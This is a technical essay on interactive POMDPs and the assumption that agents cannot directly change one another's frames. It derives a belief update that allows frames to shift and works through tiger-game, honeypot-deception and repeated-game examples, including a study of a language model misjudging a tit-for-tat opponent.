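# When one agent's actions change another agent's internal state: dropping the non-manipulability assumption in multi-agent planning

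## Interactive POMDPs and the non-manipulability assumption

An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP) is a mathematical model of how an agent should plan when it shares its surroundings with other agents. An agent is anything that senses and acts towards some end, such as a person, a robot or a program. The planning agent does not know the exact state of the world or what the other agents believe and want. It assigns probabilities to both, updates them as it acts and observes, and picks the actions with the best expected results. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) defined the model. Later researchers have applied it to communication, computer security and theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think.

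The definition includes the model non-manipulability assumption, under which an agent's actions do not directly change another agent's model, including that agent's beliefs, preferences and way of choosing. People often violate this assumption. For example, a stingy offer can make its recipient more willing to retaliate, and a partner who is still learning picks up new habits from the other's actions. Building the framework up from the single-agent case shows what the assumption does in the mathematics and how much influence it still allows.

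### The single-agent model

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has six parts. For an agent i they are:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A_i;
- a transition function T_i, which gives the probability of each next state for every present state and action;
- a set of possible observations Ω_i;
- an observation function O_i, which gives the probability of each observation for every action and resulting state;
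- a reward function R_i, which attaches a number to each state and action and so expresses what the agent prefers.

The agent never sees the state itself. It has a belief b, a probability for every state in S. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it computes a new belief:

b′(s′) = β · O_i(o | s′, a) · Σ_s T_i(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. The factor O_i then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and β rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The belief summarizes everything useful in the agent's past, so a plan only has to map beliefs to actions.

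The usual illustration is the tiger game. One of two doors hides a prize and the other hides a tiger. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger door gives −100, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Suppose the agent has one move left and assigns probability p to the tiger being on the left. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds the −1 from listening when p is above 0.9. One growl from the left moves an undecided agent from 0.5 to 0.85, where opening that door would lose 6.5 on average. A second growl from the left raises p to about 0.97, where opening it would gain about 6.7 on average.

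If a second agent can also open the doors, an ordinary POMDP can represent this agent only as noise in the transition function. For example, each door might open with probability 0.1 per step, with the tiger's location redrawn at random whenever a door opens. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point to two drawbacks. Earlier growls become less informative because the tiger may have moved since, and the first agent can learn nothing about the second, however long they interact, because the noise probabilities never change.

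### The other agent as part of the state

The I-POMDP moves the other agent, j, out of the noise and into the state. Agent i's hidden state becomes an interactive state, which pairs a physical state with a model of j:

IS_i = S × M_j

One interactive state in the tiger game is "the tiger is on the left, and j assigns probability 0.85 to this".

The set M_j can hold intentional and subintentional models. An intentional model treats j as a rational planner and consists of j's type, which is its current belief and its frame. The frame contains j's actions, possible observations, transition and observation functions, reward function and optimality criterion (for instance, whether j maximises the total reward over the next three steps or a discounted sum over an endless future). In the tiger game, j's belief is a single number, and its frame determines what it can do, how well it hears, what it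 can win or lose and how far ahead it looks. Given a type, i can predict j's action by solving j's planning problem.

A subintentional model maps j's observation history to probabilities over j's actions and describes how the environment supplies those observations. It attributes no beliefs or desires to j. The simplest such mapping gives every action the same probability. A more powerful one is a finite state controller, which moves between a few internal states as observations come in.

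If j takes i into account when planning, j's belief must cover models of i, which contain beliefs about j, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress at a finite reasoning level, which they call the "strategy level". A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical state only and treats everyone else as noise, so it is a plain POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent adds level-1 models, and so on. With M candidate models at each level, a level-l problem requires solving about M^l POMDPs, or roughly a thousand with ten candidates at level 3. The cut-off also means that no agent can represent an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does, and it may well mispredict one.

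A level-1 agent i can track a change in j's belief without observing it. Suppose i knows j's frame and knows that j starts out undecided. When both listen, i cannot hear what j hears, but it knows how accurate j's hearing is, so it knows that j's belief in "tiger left" has moved to either 0.85 or 0.15. If i itself hears a growl from the left and no sound of a door, it assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left and about 0.75 to j having come to the same view.

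Agent i's predictions of j's actions improve accordingly. If i has no idea what j believes, it starts with the same forecast as the noise model, a probability of 0.1 that j opens each door, because a j with one move left opens a door only when its belief is above 0.9 or below 0.1. In the three-step game that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through, after one growl and one silence, i expects j to listen with probability 0.966, while the noise model's probability stays at 0.8.

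### No direct mind control

In a POMDP, an action can change any part of the state. If the state includes agent j's beliefs and reward function, the formalism allows agent i to have an action that rewrites them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi held that this would violate agents' autonomy, and they excluded it with what they call a simplifying assumption: "Agents' actions do not change the other agents' models directly." This rules out direct "mind control", in their phrase. Other agents' beliefs can still change, but only because those agents update on what they observe.

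In the mathematics, the transition function now covers physical states only:

T_i : S × A × S → [0, 1]

Here A is the set of joint actions, each made up of one action for i and one for j. Without the assumption, the transition function would be defined over interactive states, and the modeller would have to specify how every joint action affects every possible model of j. In the tiger game, the transition function over physical states needs only 36 probabilities (two states × nine joint actions × two next states). A finite table could not cover the interactive states, because j's belief can be any number between 0 and 1. The model of j still changes from step to step, but through j's own Bayesian update, which i simulates. That update changes only j's belief. The frame stays the same, and the derivation of i's belief update relies on this.

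Under a parallel assumption, model non-observability, agents cannot observe each other's models directly. This restricts the observation function in the same way, to O_i : S × A × Ω_i → [0, 1]. Agent i may still infer what j wants from j's behaviour. Unlike the observation function, the reward function R_i is defined over interactive states, so i may care what j believes or prefers, though Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that usually only the physical state will matter. An I-POMDP agent can therefore prefer that j want something else, but none of its actions can change what j wants.

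The appeal to autonomy had precedents. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) described design features that give an agent control over its own beliefs and goals, including a "double filter" against influence. Nobody can change such an agent's beliefs with promises or threats, and others can influence its goals only indirectly. *Changing Institutional Goals and Beliefs of Autonomous Agents*, a paper on how institutions change, is stricter and lets neither other agents nor the environment alter an autonomous agent's goals and beliefs. Outsiders can alter only the responsibilities and powers of its role. The I-POMDP is more permissive, since the environment changes beliefs at every step.

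Autonomy, though, justifies only part of what the formalism imposes. It is a reason to stop i from directly changing j's internal state, but not to rule out changes in j's preferences in response to what j observes. For example, a player may turn spiteful after seeing a stingy offer. An I-POMDP cannot represent that change, because observations update the player's belief but leave the frame fixed. The word "directly" seems to allow such cases, even though the mathematics excludes them. When Gmytrasiewicz returned to the assumption in 2020, he equated it with the condition that agents' frames remain constant, which is a stronger claim than the absence of direct manipulation and is the one that excludes these cases.

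Later papers tend to adopt the assumption in a sentence. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) does so in a parenthesis, and *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards* (2020) repeats both assumptions, with the same consequences for the transition and observation functions.

The model is still in use. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes its framework as, to some extent, an instantiation of it. The agent in this framework estimates how deeply its opponents reason on average. It starts from a prior with parameters a and b, and after m rounds in which the opponent played at levels k_1 to k_m, its estimate is (a + Σk) / (b + m). An opponent may play at a different level each round, but the framework treats those levels as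 draws from one distribution. The agent learns the mean of that distribution, but its actions do not change the mean.

### Harsanyi's lottery

Fixed types are much older than the I-POMDP. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, faced the same regress of expectations, in which one player's action depends on what that player believes the other's payoffs are, on what the other believes the first player's payoffs are, and so on. Harsanyi replaced the game with an equivalent one in which nature first conducts a lottery.

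In Harsanyi's example of two firms competing on price, four random events take place before either firm chooses a strategy. Two determine the firms' costs and financial resources, and therefore their payoff functions, while the other two determine how much each firm knows about its rival. Each firm learns the outcomes that concern itself, and both know the joint probabilities of all four events. In this scheme, a player's type covers both its payoffs and its beliefs, and the random events determine both before play starts.

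Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi adapted Harsanyi's notion of a type so that an agent's belief changes at every step while its frame stays fixed. They also dropped the common prior over types, so each agent plans from its own subjective beliefs. Harsanyi's players choose a strategy once, after a lottery assigns their types, so a type has little occasion to change. I-POMDP agents may interact indefinitely, and a constant frame is a much stronger assumption over a long interaction.

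### Influence that the assumption permits

One agent can still do a lot to another whose frame stays constant. The two-agent tiger game provides the clearest example. When j opens a door, i hears a creak from that side 90% of the time if it is listening, and the game then places the tiger behind a random door again. Suppose i is fairly sure where the tiger is, listens, and hears a creak. In the three-step plan that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi computed, i then gives less weight to its earlier belief about where the tiger is. If it next hears two growls from the same side, it opens the other door, even if it first thought that door was dangerous. It also infers that j will not open a door for the next two steps. j's action has therefore changed i's beliefs about the tiger and about j, but not i's payoffs, hearing or way of choosing.

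A message is a purer case because it changes nothing physical. *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) added messages to the framework and called the result communicative I-POMDPs. Sending a message is an action, receiving one is an observation, and the message enters only the listener's belief update. In the worked example, two agents with the same payoffs face the doors, but their hearing is now only 60% accurate. An agent on its own that hears only growls from the left needs seven of them to reach a belief of 0.94 that the tiger is there, which happens at time step 8. When the two agents also exchange honest reports of their beliefs, and the reports agree, the agent reaches that belief at step 5 and opens the right-hand door.

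A message meant to change another agent's beliefs does not violate the non-manipulability assumption, because the listener works out how much to believe. It considers how likely the speaker would be to send that message, given the speaker's beliefs and interests. If i suspects that j would profit from misleading it, a report of 0.6 changes i's beliefs less, and repeated conflicts between j's reports and i's own observations make i think it more likely that j is not a friend. This revises i's opinion of j's frame without changing the frame itself.

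One corner of the model comes close to the line. A level-0 listener has no model of the speaker with which to judge sincerity, so Gmytrasiewicz proposes that it simply average the message into its belief, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × message

In the example, w is 1, so a report of 0.6 leaves this listener at exactly 0.6, whatever it believed before, and a speaker who knows this can set its belief at will. Gmytrasiewicz acknowledges that this rule is not Bayesian and that such a listener may be gullible. This suggests that the listener's own reasoning protects it from mind control, and that receiving the influence as an observation is not enough to protect it.

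Deception works through the same channel. Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020), in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, modelled a defender who watches an intruder on a honeypot, a computer set up as bait. The intruder is one of three types: a thief of private data, a saboteur who alters critical data, or someone who wants lasting access to the system. The honeypot holds no valuable data, so the defender plants decoy files when the intruder searches it. The intruder initially thinks decoys are unlikely and cannot tell them from real files, so it concludes that the data are there and continues, which reveals its goal. The deception can fail, because an intruder who finds an unexpected kind of data may begin to suspect it.

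Both in simulation and on a real machine, this defender recognised the intruder's intent better than a defender who did not engage the intruder or one who put out every decoy at once. The three intruder types are frames. Each simulation draws one at random at the start, much as nature does in Harsanyi's model, and keeps it to the end. The defender tries to find out what the intruder wants but cannot change it. Shinde and colleagues write of manipulating attackers into revealing actions, and they adopt the non-manipulability assumption in the same paper. This is consistent because the assumption forbids far less than the everyday word "manipulation" covers.

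Agents can also affect one another's senses. In a footnote, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accommodate this by putting the factors that govern sensing into the physical state S, where actions may change them. The honeypot has such a factor, a state variable for false reports about the intruder's privileges. Once the defender sets it, an intruder who checks whether it has administrator rights can get a misleading answer. The intruder's observation function stays the same and only its input changes, just as switching off a light changes what people see without changing their eyesight. Gmytrasiewicz mentions a more drastic alternative, relaxing the non-manipulability assumption to let agents disable each other's sensors or actuators. That changes the observation function or the set of actions itself, and therefore the agent's frame.

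A modeller could also try to represent changing preferences without formally changing the frame. Rewards depend on the state, so one could add "j's mood" to S and let j's rewards vary with it. But j would then plan with a single reward function that ranks outcomes across all its moods, and if its transition function is accurate, it would foresee its mood changes and plan around them. People who lose their temper seldom work like that. They judge by one standard before an insult and by another after it, and in the 2005 definition that standard is part of the frame.

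| What changes in agent j | Example | Where it enters the model | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | A creaking door, a message, a decoy file | j's own update after an observation | Allowed |
| Sensing, through the environment | A false report about the intruder's privileges | A factor in S on which j's observations depend | Allowed |
| Preferences or decision rule | A stingy offer that turns a player spiteful | Nowhere, because j's frame stays constant | Excluded |

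## The belief update when another agent's frame can change

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) derive agent i's belief update in the appendix to their paper. A single factor in that update keeps agent j's frame constant. Replacing it gives an update that allows j's preferences, senses or decision rule to change during the interaction.

### The step that fixes the frame

Let F stand for j's frame. An interactive state is then a triple, is = (s, b_j, F), made up of the physical state, j's belief and j's frame. A prime marks values after the step, and a = (a_i, a_j) is the joint action. Agent i knows its own action and its own observation o_i, but not what j did. By Bayes' theorem, i's new belief is

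b_i′(is′) = β · Σ_is b_i(is) · Σ_{a_j} Pr(a_j | b_j, F) · O_i(o_i | s′, a) · Pr(is′ | is, a)

For each earlier state, i predicts j's action by solving j's planning problem, weights that prediction by how well i's own observation fits, and multiplies the result by the probability of moving from is to is′. The constant β normalizes the updated belief, as in a POMDP.

The last factor describes how the interactive state changes, and it splits into three:

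Pr(is′ | is, a) = Pr(s′ | is, a) · Pr(F′ | s′, is, a) · Pr(b_j′ | s′, F′, is, a)

The factor for s′ is the physical transition function, T_i(s′ | s, a). The factor for b_j′ is j's own learning. It sums over everything j might have observed:

Σ_{o_j} O_j(o_j | s′, a) · τ(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j′)

Here τ equals 1 if j's Bayesian update turns b_j into b_j′, and 0 otherwise. The remaining term is the probability of the new frame. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use the non-manipulability assumption to replace it with an indicator, I(F, F′), which equals 1 if the old and new frames are identical and 0 otherwise.

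The indicator is easy to miss in the published formula because it appears only as a condition under a summation sign. In the last line of the proof, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi remove the indicator and restrict the first sum to earlier states in which F = F′.

This condition excludes tampering, changes of heart, and even slow drift that nobody caused. In subintentional models, j's rule for choosing actions likewise stays fixed while its observation history grows. The organisation model in *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards* has an equivalent step, a delta function that equals 1 only if j's old and new policies match.

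### A shift rule in its place

The 2005 paper does not relax the indicator. The generalisation below is derived here from the published proof and is not itself a published result.

Let G(F′ | F, a, o_j) be the probability that j has frame F′ after the step, given its old frame, the joint action and what j observed. For any F, a and o_j, these probabilities add up to 1 over the possible new frames. One observation can both inform j and change its frame, so G belongs inside the sum over j's observations:

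b_i′(s′, b_j′, F′) = β · Σ_{s, b_j, F} b_i(s, b_j, F) · Σ_{a_j} Pr(a_j | b_j, F) · O_i(o_i | s′, a) · T_i(s′ | s, a) · Σ_{o_j} O_F(o_j | s′, a) · τ_F(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j′) · G(F′ | F, a, o_j)

The factors are as follows:

- b_i(s, b_j, F) is i's earlier belief. The sum now covers all earlier frames, not just the one that matches F′.
- Pr(a_j | b_j, F) is the probability of j's action, which j chose under its old frame.
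- O_i(o_i | s′, a) is the probability of i's own observation. It does not depend on F′, so i never sees a shift directly and can only infer it from what j does later.
- T_i(s′ | s, a) is the physical transition, as before.
- O_F(o_j | s′, a) is the probability that j, with the senses of its old frame, observes o_j.
- τ_F(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j′) is 1 if the old frame's Bayesian update leads from b_j to b_j′.
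- G(F′ | F, a, o_j) is the probability of the shift.

If G is the indicator, the update reduces to the 2005 version. G describes tampering if it varies with i's action but not with o_j, and a partner who reacts to events if it varies only with o_j. Agent i still cannot set j's belief directly, because b_j changes only through τ.

The subscripts on O_F and τ_F follow the convention that the old frame processes the observation before the frame changes. The 2005 proof attaches the new frame to τ, which makes no difference when the old and new frames are the same. But suppose j thinks the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and hears a growl from the left in the same step in which its hearing accuracy drops from 85% to 60%. Under the convention, j's belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85, compared with 0.60 under the opposite order. The opposite order is equally coherent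 and suits cases such as a person who is already angry when reading a message, but a modeller has to choose one order and use it consistently.

The formula also assumes that j does not foresee that it may soon want something else, because agent i predicts a_j by solving j's planning problem with F held constant. To model a j that anticipates its own shifts, i would need to include G in that planning problem.

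The old and new frames must share the same physical states and reasoning level, because the belief b_j has to make sense in both. For example, a level-0 belief contains no models of i, so if j moved up to level 1, the update would need an extra rule to supply some.

### The theorems that survive

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proved three properties that make I-POMDPs workable. All three still hold when G is added, provided that G meets certain conditions on what it may depend on.

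The belief is still a sufficient summary of the past. In the 2005 paper, this follows from the form of the update, which uses only quantities from the previous step. G also depends on the old frame, the latest actions and j's latest observation, but each of these is either known or summed over in the update. The belief would no longer be sufficient if G depended on earlier steps, for instance if j turned hostile at the third insult. Adding the missing history to the state fixes this, here by treating "insulted once" and "insulted twice" as separate frames. *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards* handles a similar problem the same way. Its workers receive a bonus that depends on earlier rewards, so the state includes an extra number that stores them.

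Value iteration still converges. This is the standard method for computing how much each belief is worth: start from any guess U and improve it repeatedly with the operator H, where

HU(b_i) = max over a_i of { Σ_is b_i(is) · ER_i(is, a_i) + γ · Σ_{o_i} Pr(o_i | a_i, b_i) · U(b_i′) }

ER_i is i's expected immediate reward given the likely actions of j, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When two guesses at the values, U and V, are compared at the same belief and action, the immediate rewards cancel, leaving γ times a weighted average of the gaps between U and V. Each application of H therefore reduces the largest gap to at most γ times its previous size. The argument depends only on the weights Pr(o_i | a_i, b_i) adding up to 1. G changes which belief b_i′ follows an observation, but not these weights, since the shift comes after the observation. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger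 than 10 in size, 66 applications of H bring the values within 0.1 of the correct ones whether or not frames shift, though each application may take much longer when they do.

The value function also stays piecewise linear and convex, which means that

U(b_i) = max over α of Σ_is b_i(is) · α(is)

Each α gives the value of one conditional plan in every interactive state, so a planner can store a set of plans instead of a value for each of infinitely many beliefs. The proof builds longer plans from shorter ones. The value of a plan in state "is" is the immediate reward plus γ times a weighted sum of later values, where the weights are the factors of the belief update, which now include G. As long as none of these factors depends on b_i, each plan's expected value is linear in b_i, and the maximum over plans is piecewise linear and convex.

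The condition fails if j's shifts depend on what i privately believes. Suppose i's next reward is 1 if j is friendly and 0 if j is hostile, and i assigns probability d to j being hostile. A friendly j stays friendly, while a hostile j can read i's face and softens with probability 1 − d, the trust that i places in it. The expected reward is

(1 − d) + d(1 − d) = 1 − d²

This curve is neither piecewise linear nor convex. When i is undecided (d = 0.5), it expects 0.75. If i first learned which kind of partner it had, it would expect 1 half the time and 0 the other half, or 0.5 on average. Learning this would make i worse off, which cannot happen when the value function is convex. In the ordinary case, i's beliefs affect j only through i's actions, which G already accounts for.

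Treating the generalised model as just a large POMDP with (s, b_j, F) as its hidden state would require a transition function that includes nested beliefs, and writing that function down would require solving the other agent's planning problem. Standard POMDP software does not accept such a function. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* warns against this treatment, and the warning applies with or without G.

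### What constant frames had provided

When frames are constant, i's belief divides into a separate block for each frame. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* represents a level-1 belief as one density over j's possible beliefs for each pair of physical state and frame, so the tiger game with two frames has four densities. Under the 2005 update, probability never moves between the two densities for one frame and the two for the other, and only the constant β connects them. An agent could run a separate calculation for each frame and compare how well each had predicted its observations. With G, probability can move from any of the four densities to any other, so the calculations have to run together.

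The blocks also make some conclusions irreversible. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies agents that hold beliefs over a list of possible types for a partner, where each type is a complete rule of behaviour. In one example, one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the partner's type is chosen at random each round. The standard update multiplies together the probabilities a type assigned to each past action, so a single action permanently rules out the type that never plays it. Once the partner has played both A and B, both types have probability zero and the belief is undefined.

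A shift rule avoids this breakdown. If G assigns probability 0.5 to each type after every round, seeing A shows that the partner was the A type in that round, and the forecast for the next round correctly returns to 50–50. A type whose probability is now zero can regain probability at the next step.

Albrecht and colleagues' remedy is to add the probabilities of past actions instead of multiplying them. In the same example, this recovers the 50–50 split without being given it in advance, whereas the update with G has to start from the right G. But the sum ignores order, so ten rounds of A followed by ten of B give the same belief as twenty rounds of strict alternation. The belief therefore can't distinguish a partner who changed once, perhaps for a reason, from one who changes all the time. The sum can also be wrong about a partner who never changes. If the partner always plays A and the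 alternative type plays A or B at random, the belief in the true type settles at two thirds. The model reassigns types by chance, regardless of what any agent does.

Even when no probability reaches zero, assuming that frames are constant makes beliefs very slow to reverse. Suppose a friendly j always shares, a hostile j always grabs, and i perceives which of the two happened with 80% accuracy. Each apparent act of sharing multiplies the odds on "friendly" by four, so twenty of them take i from even odds to about a trillion to one. If j then turned hostile, i would need twenty apparent grabs in a row to return to even odds. If i's model instead lets the frame change with probability 0.05 per step in either direction, i's probability that j is friendly has levelled off at about 0.98 after the same twenty observations. One apparent grab then lowers it to 0.78, and a second to 0.43.

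An update that allows for frame changes can leave i uncertain about j's present frame however long they interact. For a partner with one fixed type, Albrecht and colleagues proved that the standary update eventually yields predictions arbitrarily close to correct, provided the true type is on the list and every type on it starts with a positive probability. They extended a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, which Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had already carried over to I-POMDPs in 2006. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, classifies modelling methods by their assumptions, including whether a partner's behaviour may change.

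### How many candidate models

Shinde and colleagues note that modellers typically give i a finite set of candidate models of j and update them after every interaction. The set grows quickly even when frames are constant. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) bounds this growth for a graphical version of the I-POMDP. Each step multiplies the number of models by at most the number of j's actions times the number of j's observations. The tiger game has six observations, since each of two growls can come with a creak from the left, a creak from the right or no creak. A model with a single best action therefore has up to six successors.

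With two frames and one starting belief for each, constant frames give each model up to six successors per step, so there are at most 2 × 6³ = 432 candidate models after three steps. If either frame can change into the other, each model has up to twelve successors, and the maximum is 2 × 12³ = 3,456. Frame changes therefore multiply the maximum by the number of frames raised to the number of steps, which is 8 after three steps and 1,024 after ten.

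The actual growth depends on how the frames differ. Suppose both frames start with the same belief, differ only in their rewards, and lead j to choose the same actions. Then j's belief after three observations doesn't depend on which frames it had along the way, so 6³ beliefs combined with two frames give 432 again. The count rises when j's observation function or actions differ between frames.

Merging models of j saves much time and memory when frames are constant. Zeng and Doshi group the models that prescribe the same behaviour for all remaining steps and keep one from each group. This leaves i's best plan unchanged, because i's plan depends only on what j will do. In their tests on the tiger game, with i at level 1, merging cut the time for a four-step plan from 5.8 seconds to 0.47. An eight-step plan took 10.5 seconds with merging, but the computation ran out of memory without it.

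Shifts make this kind of merging unsafe. Suppose j has two steps left, the tiger stays put, and i considers two models of j, with beliefs of 0.72 and 0.80 that the tiger is on the left. In both models, j listens first, then opens the right-hand door after a growl from the left and listens again otherwise, so Zeng and Doshi's test would merge them. After a growl from the left, the beliefs rise to about 0.94 and 0.96. If j becomes more cautious at that point, so that the penalty for meeting the tiger is 200 instead of 100, opening the door is better than listening only when the belief is above about 0.95. j would then listen in the first model and open the door in the second. Two models are therefore interchangeable only if they predict the same behaviour after every shift that G allows.

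Zeng and Doshi allow for uncertainty about j's frame, a milder complication than a frame that changes. Their exact grouping still works because it compares models by their solutions rather than their contents. But they warn that their shortcut of treating models with similar beliefs as equivalent becomes less accurate, since agents with similar beliefs but different rewards may well act differently.

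### Whether a fixed model would do

A defender of the 2005 model can reply that a partner who shares until it sees a stingy offer, then retaliates ever after, does not break the model. A subintentional model can use any computable function of j's observation history, and this partner's behavior is one such function. The function stays the same as the history grows, so the indicator is satisfied at every step.

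Albrecht and colleagues describe partners of this kind. In one of their examples, two types respond to cooperation with cooperation. If the other player defects, one type switches to defecting forever with probability 0.1, and the other does so with probability 0.5. Each counts as a single fixed type because, in their framework, a type is a "blackbox" program that takes the whole history as input and can learn and change to any extent.

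Fixed models can also represent random changes in j, because the modeller can treat the random outcomes as drawn before play begins, as in Harsanyi's lottery. Suppose each stingy offer has a 30% chance of turning j hostile for good, and there will be three such offers. Four fixed models cover the possibilities that j turns hostile at the first offer, at the second, at the third, or never. Their starting probabilities are 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and 0.343.

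So the objection is correct about behaviour, at least where j's own observations trigger the shift and the shift affects j's preferences or decision rule. For any such G, some collection of fixed models predicts the same actions. Zeng and Doshi's result on merging seems to strengthen the objection. If i's plan depends only on what j will do, it might seem that i doesn't need to track j's beliefs and preferences.

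But i needs that bookkeeping to make its predictions. An intentional model derives j's action in each situation from a belief and a reward function. A bare function from histories to actions has to specify an action for every history, and the tiger game has 43 histories over three steps and about 12 million over ten. A shift rule for two frames needs at most 108 probabilities (two frames × nine joint actions × six observations), however long the game lasts. A short program could generate the function, but for a partner who plans, that program is likely to be "plan with these rewards until the insult, then with those", which is the two-frame model in a form that i cannot reason about.

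A subintentional model of j contains no beliefs, so i cannot use nested reasoning to work out whether j expects generosity from i or suspects a trick. Nor can i tell whether a message persuaded j or annoyed it, because the model only adds the message to a history that leads to some action. The 2005 definition also lets i have preferences about what j believes or wants, but a subintentional model has no beliefs or wants for those preferences to refer to. If the game's payoffs change, i can still predict j's actions from a reward function, but a table of reactions compiled under the old payoffs may be useless.

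These drawbacks do not always matter. If agent i needs only a forecast for one familiar game, a fixed function may be simpler. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy faced the same choice in experiments with human players. They let people move between several simple types rather than writing one complex type that contained them all.

The fixed function cannot represent some shifts. Suppose i slips a sedative into j's drink, and j neither tastes it nor notices its effects. With or without the sedative, j has the same observation history, but its behaviour differs, so no function of that history can produce both behaviours. The shift rule can, because G depends on i's action as well as on j's observation. The formalism also lets j's observations depend on i's actions, so "sedated" could be added to them. But j would then "observe" something it never perceives, and the direct influence that Gmytrasiewicz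 and Doshi set out to exclude would return, relabelled as an observation.

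## Inferring an internal state that moves

Suppose agent i, the observer, plays a repeated game with a partner who is either calm or irritated. A calm partner cooperates with probability 0.9 and an irritated one with probability 0.2. The observer sees every move but not the partner's mood, and initially considers the two moods equally likely. How concerned the observer should be after a single defection depends on whether the mood can change and on what changes it.

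### A calm partner defects

If the mood is fixed, each cooperative move multiplies the odds on "calm" by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each defection multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. Ten cooperative moves in a row take even odds to 4.5¹⁰, about 3.4 million to 1. Seven straight defections then divide the odds by about 2.1 million, but they are still 1.6 to 1 in favour of calm, and it takes an eighth defection to turn them against it.

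Now let the mood switch, in either direction, with probability 0.1 before each of the partner's moves. The observer's update then has two steps. If p is the present belief in calm, the observer first predicts the mood at the partner's next move:

p⁻ = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The move itself then corrects the prediction:

- after cooperation, new p = 0.9p⁻ / [0.9p⁻ + 0.2(1 − p⁻)]
- after a defection, new p = 0.1p⁻ / [0.1p⁻ + 0.8(1 − p⁻)]

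A run of cooperative moves raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.82, 0.93, 0.96 and then 0.97, where it levels off. From then on, each prediction lowers it to about 0.876, and the next cooperative move raises it back to 0.97. If the next move is a defection instead, the belief falls to 0.0876 / (0.0876 + 0.0992), or about 0.47. A second defection lowers it to 0.10.

So far the switches have had no cause. Suppose instead that they depend on the observer's own last move. A stingy move irritates a calm partner with probability 0.5 and never calms an irritated one. A generous move calms an irritated partner with probability 0.4 and never irritates a calm one. This is a small case of the shift rule G, and it changes only the prediction step:

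- after a stingy move, p⁻ = 0.5p
- after a generous move, p⁻ = p + 0.4(1 − p)

The observer again starts from 0.97, and the partner again defects.

| | Switches by chance | After a stingy move | After a generous move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in calm beforehand | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Predicted belief, p⁻ | 0.876 | 0.485 | 0.982 |
| Calm and defects, 0.1p⁻ | 0.0876 | 0.0485 | 0.0982 |
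| Irritated and defects, 0.8(1 − p⁻) | 0.0992 | 0.4120 | 0.0144 |
| Belief in calm afterwards | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

The same defection is strong evidence of irritation after a stingy move but probably a slip after a generous one. An observer that ignores its own last move estimates the probability of irritation at 0.47 in both cases, which is too trusting in the first and too suspicious in the second. Suspecting irritation can also lead the observer to cause it. If the observer answers the slip with a stingy move, it irritates a calm partner with probability 0.87 × 0.5, or about 0.44.

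### Bad partners and provoked ones

A third kind of partner is hostile and defects 80% of the time, whatever the observer does. After five stingy moves in a row, a partner who started out calm is still calm with probability 1/32. From then on, the provoked partner and the hostile one behave almost identically, so more stingy rounds give the observer almost no evidence about which it faces. A generous move helps distinguish them because it calms the provoked partner with probability 0.4. This raises that partner's chance of cooperating to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, compared with 0.2 for the hostile one. After three generous moves, the chances are 0.75 and 0.2. But an observer that has already decided the partner is hostile sees little reason to be generous.

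Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, found a language model making this mistake. A small open model with 14 billion parameters played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each against five simple programs. One of them, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. Das and Dube inserted a multiple-choice question about the opponent's identity after each sentence of the model's written reasoning and recorded the probability of each answer. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defects, and it retaliated. In almost half of the tit-for-tat rounds, the model ended with the wrong identification. In 94.6% of those, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

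Part of this was unavoidable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and both programs would produce ten mutual defections. A cooperative move would have distinguished them in the next round.

### Reactions that stay hidden until triggered

While a calm partner receives only generous moves, the observer learns nothing about how likely a stingy move is to irritate it, no matter how many rounds they play. After one stingy move, a susceptible partner defects with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45 and an unflappable one with probability 0.1, so a defection multiplies the odds that the partner is susceptible by 4.5. But half the time the test irritates a susceptible partner, which then needs 2.5 generous moves on average to calm down.

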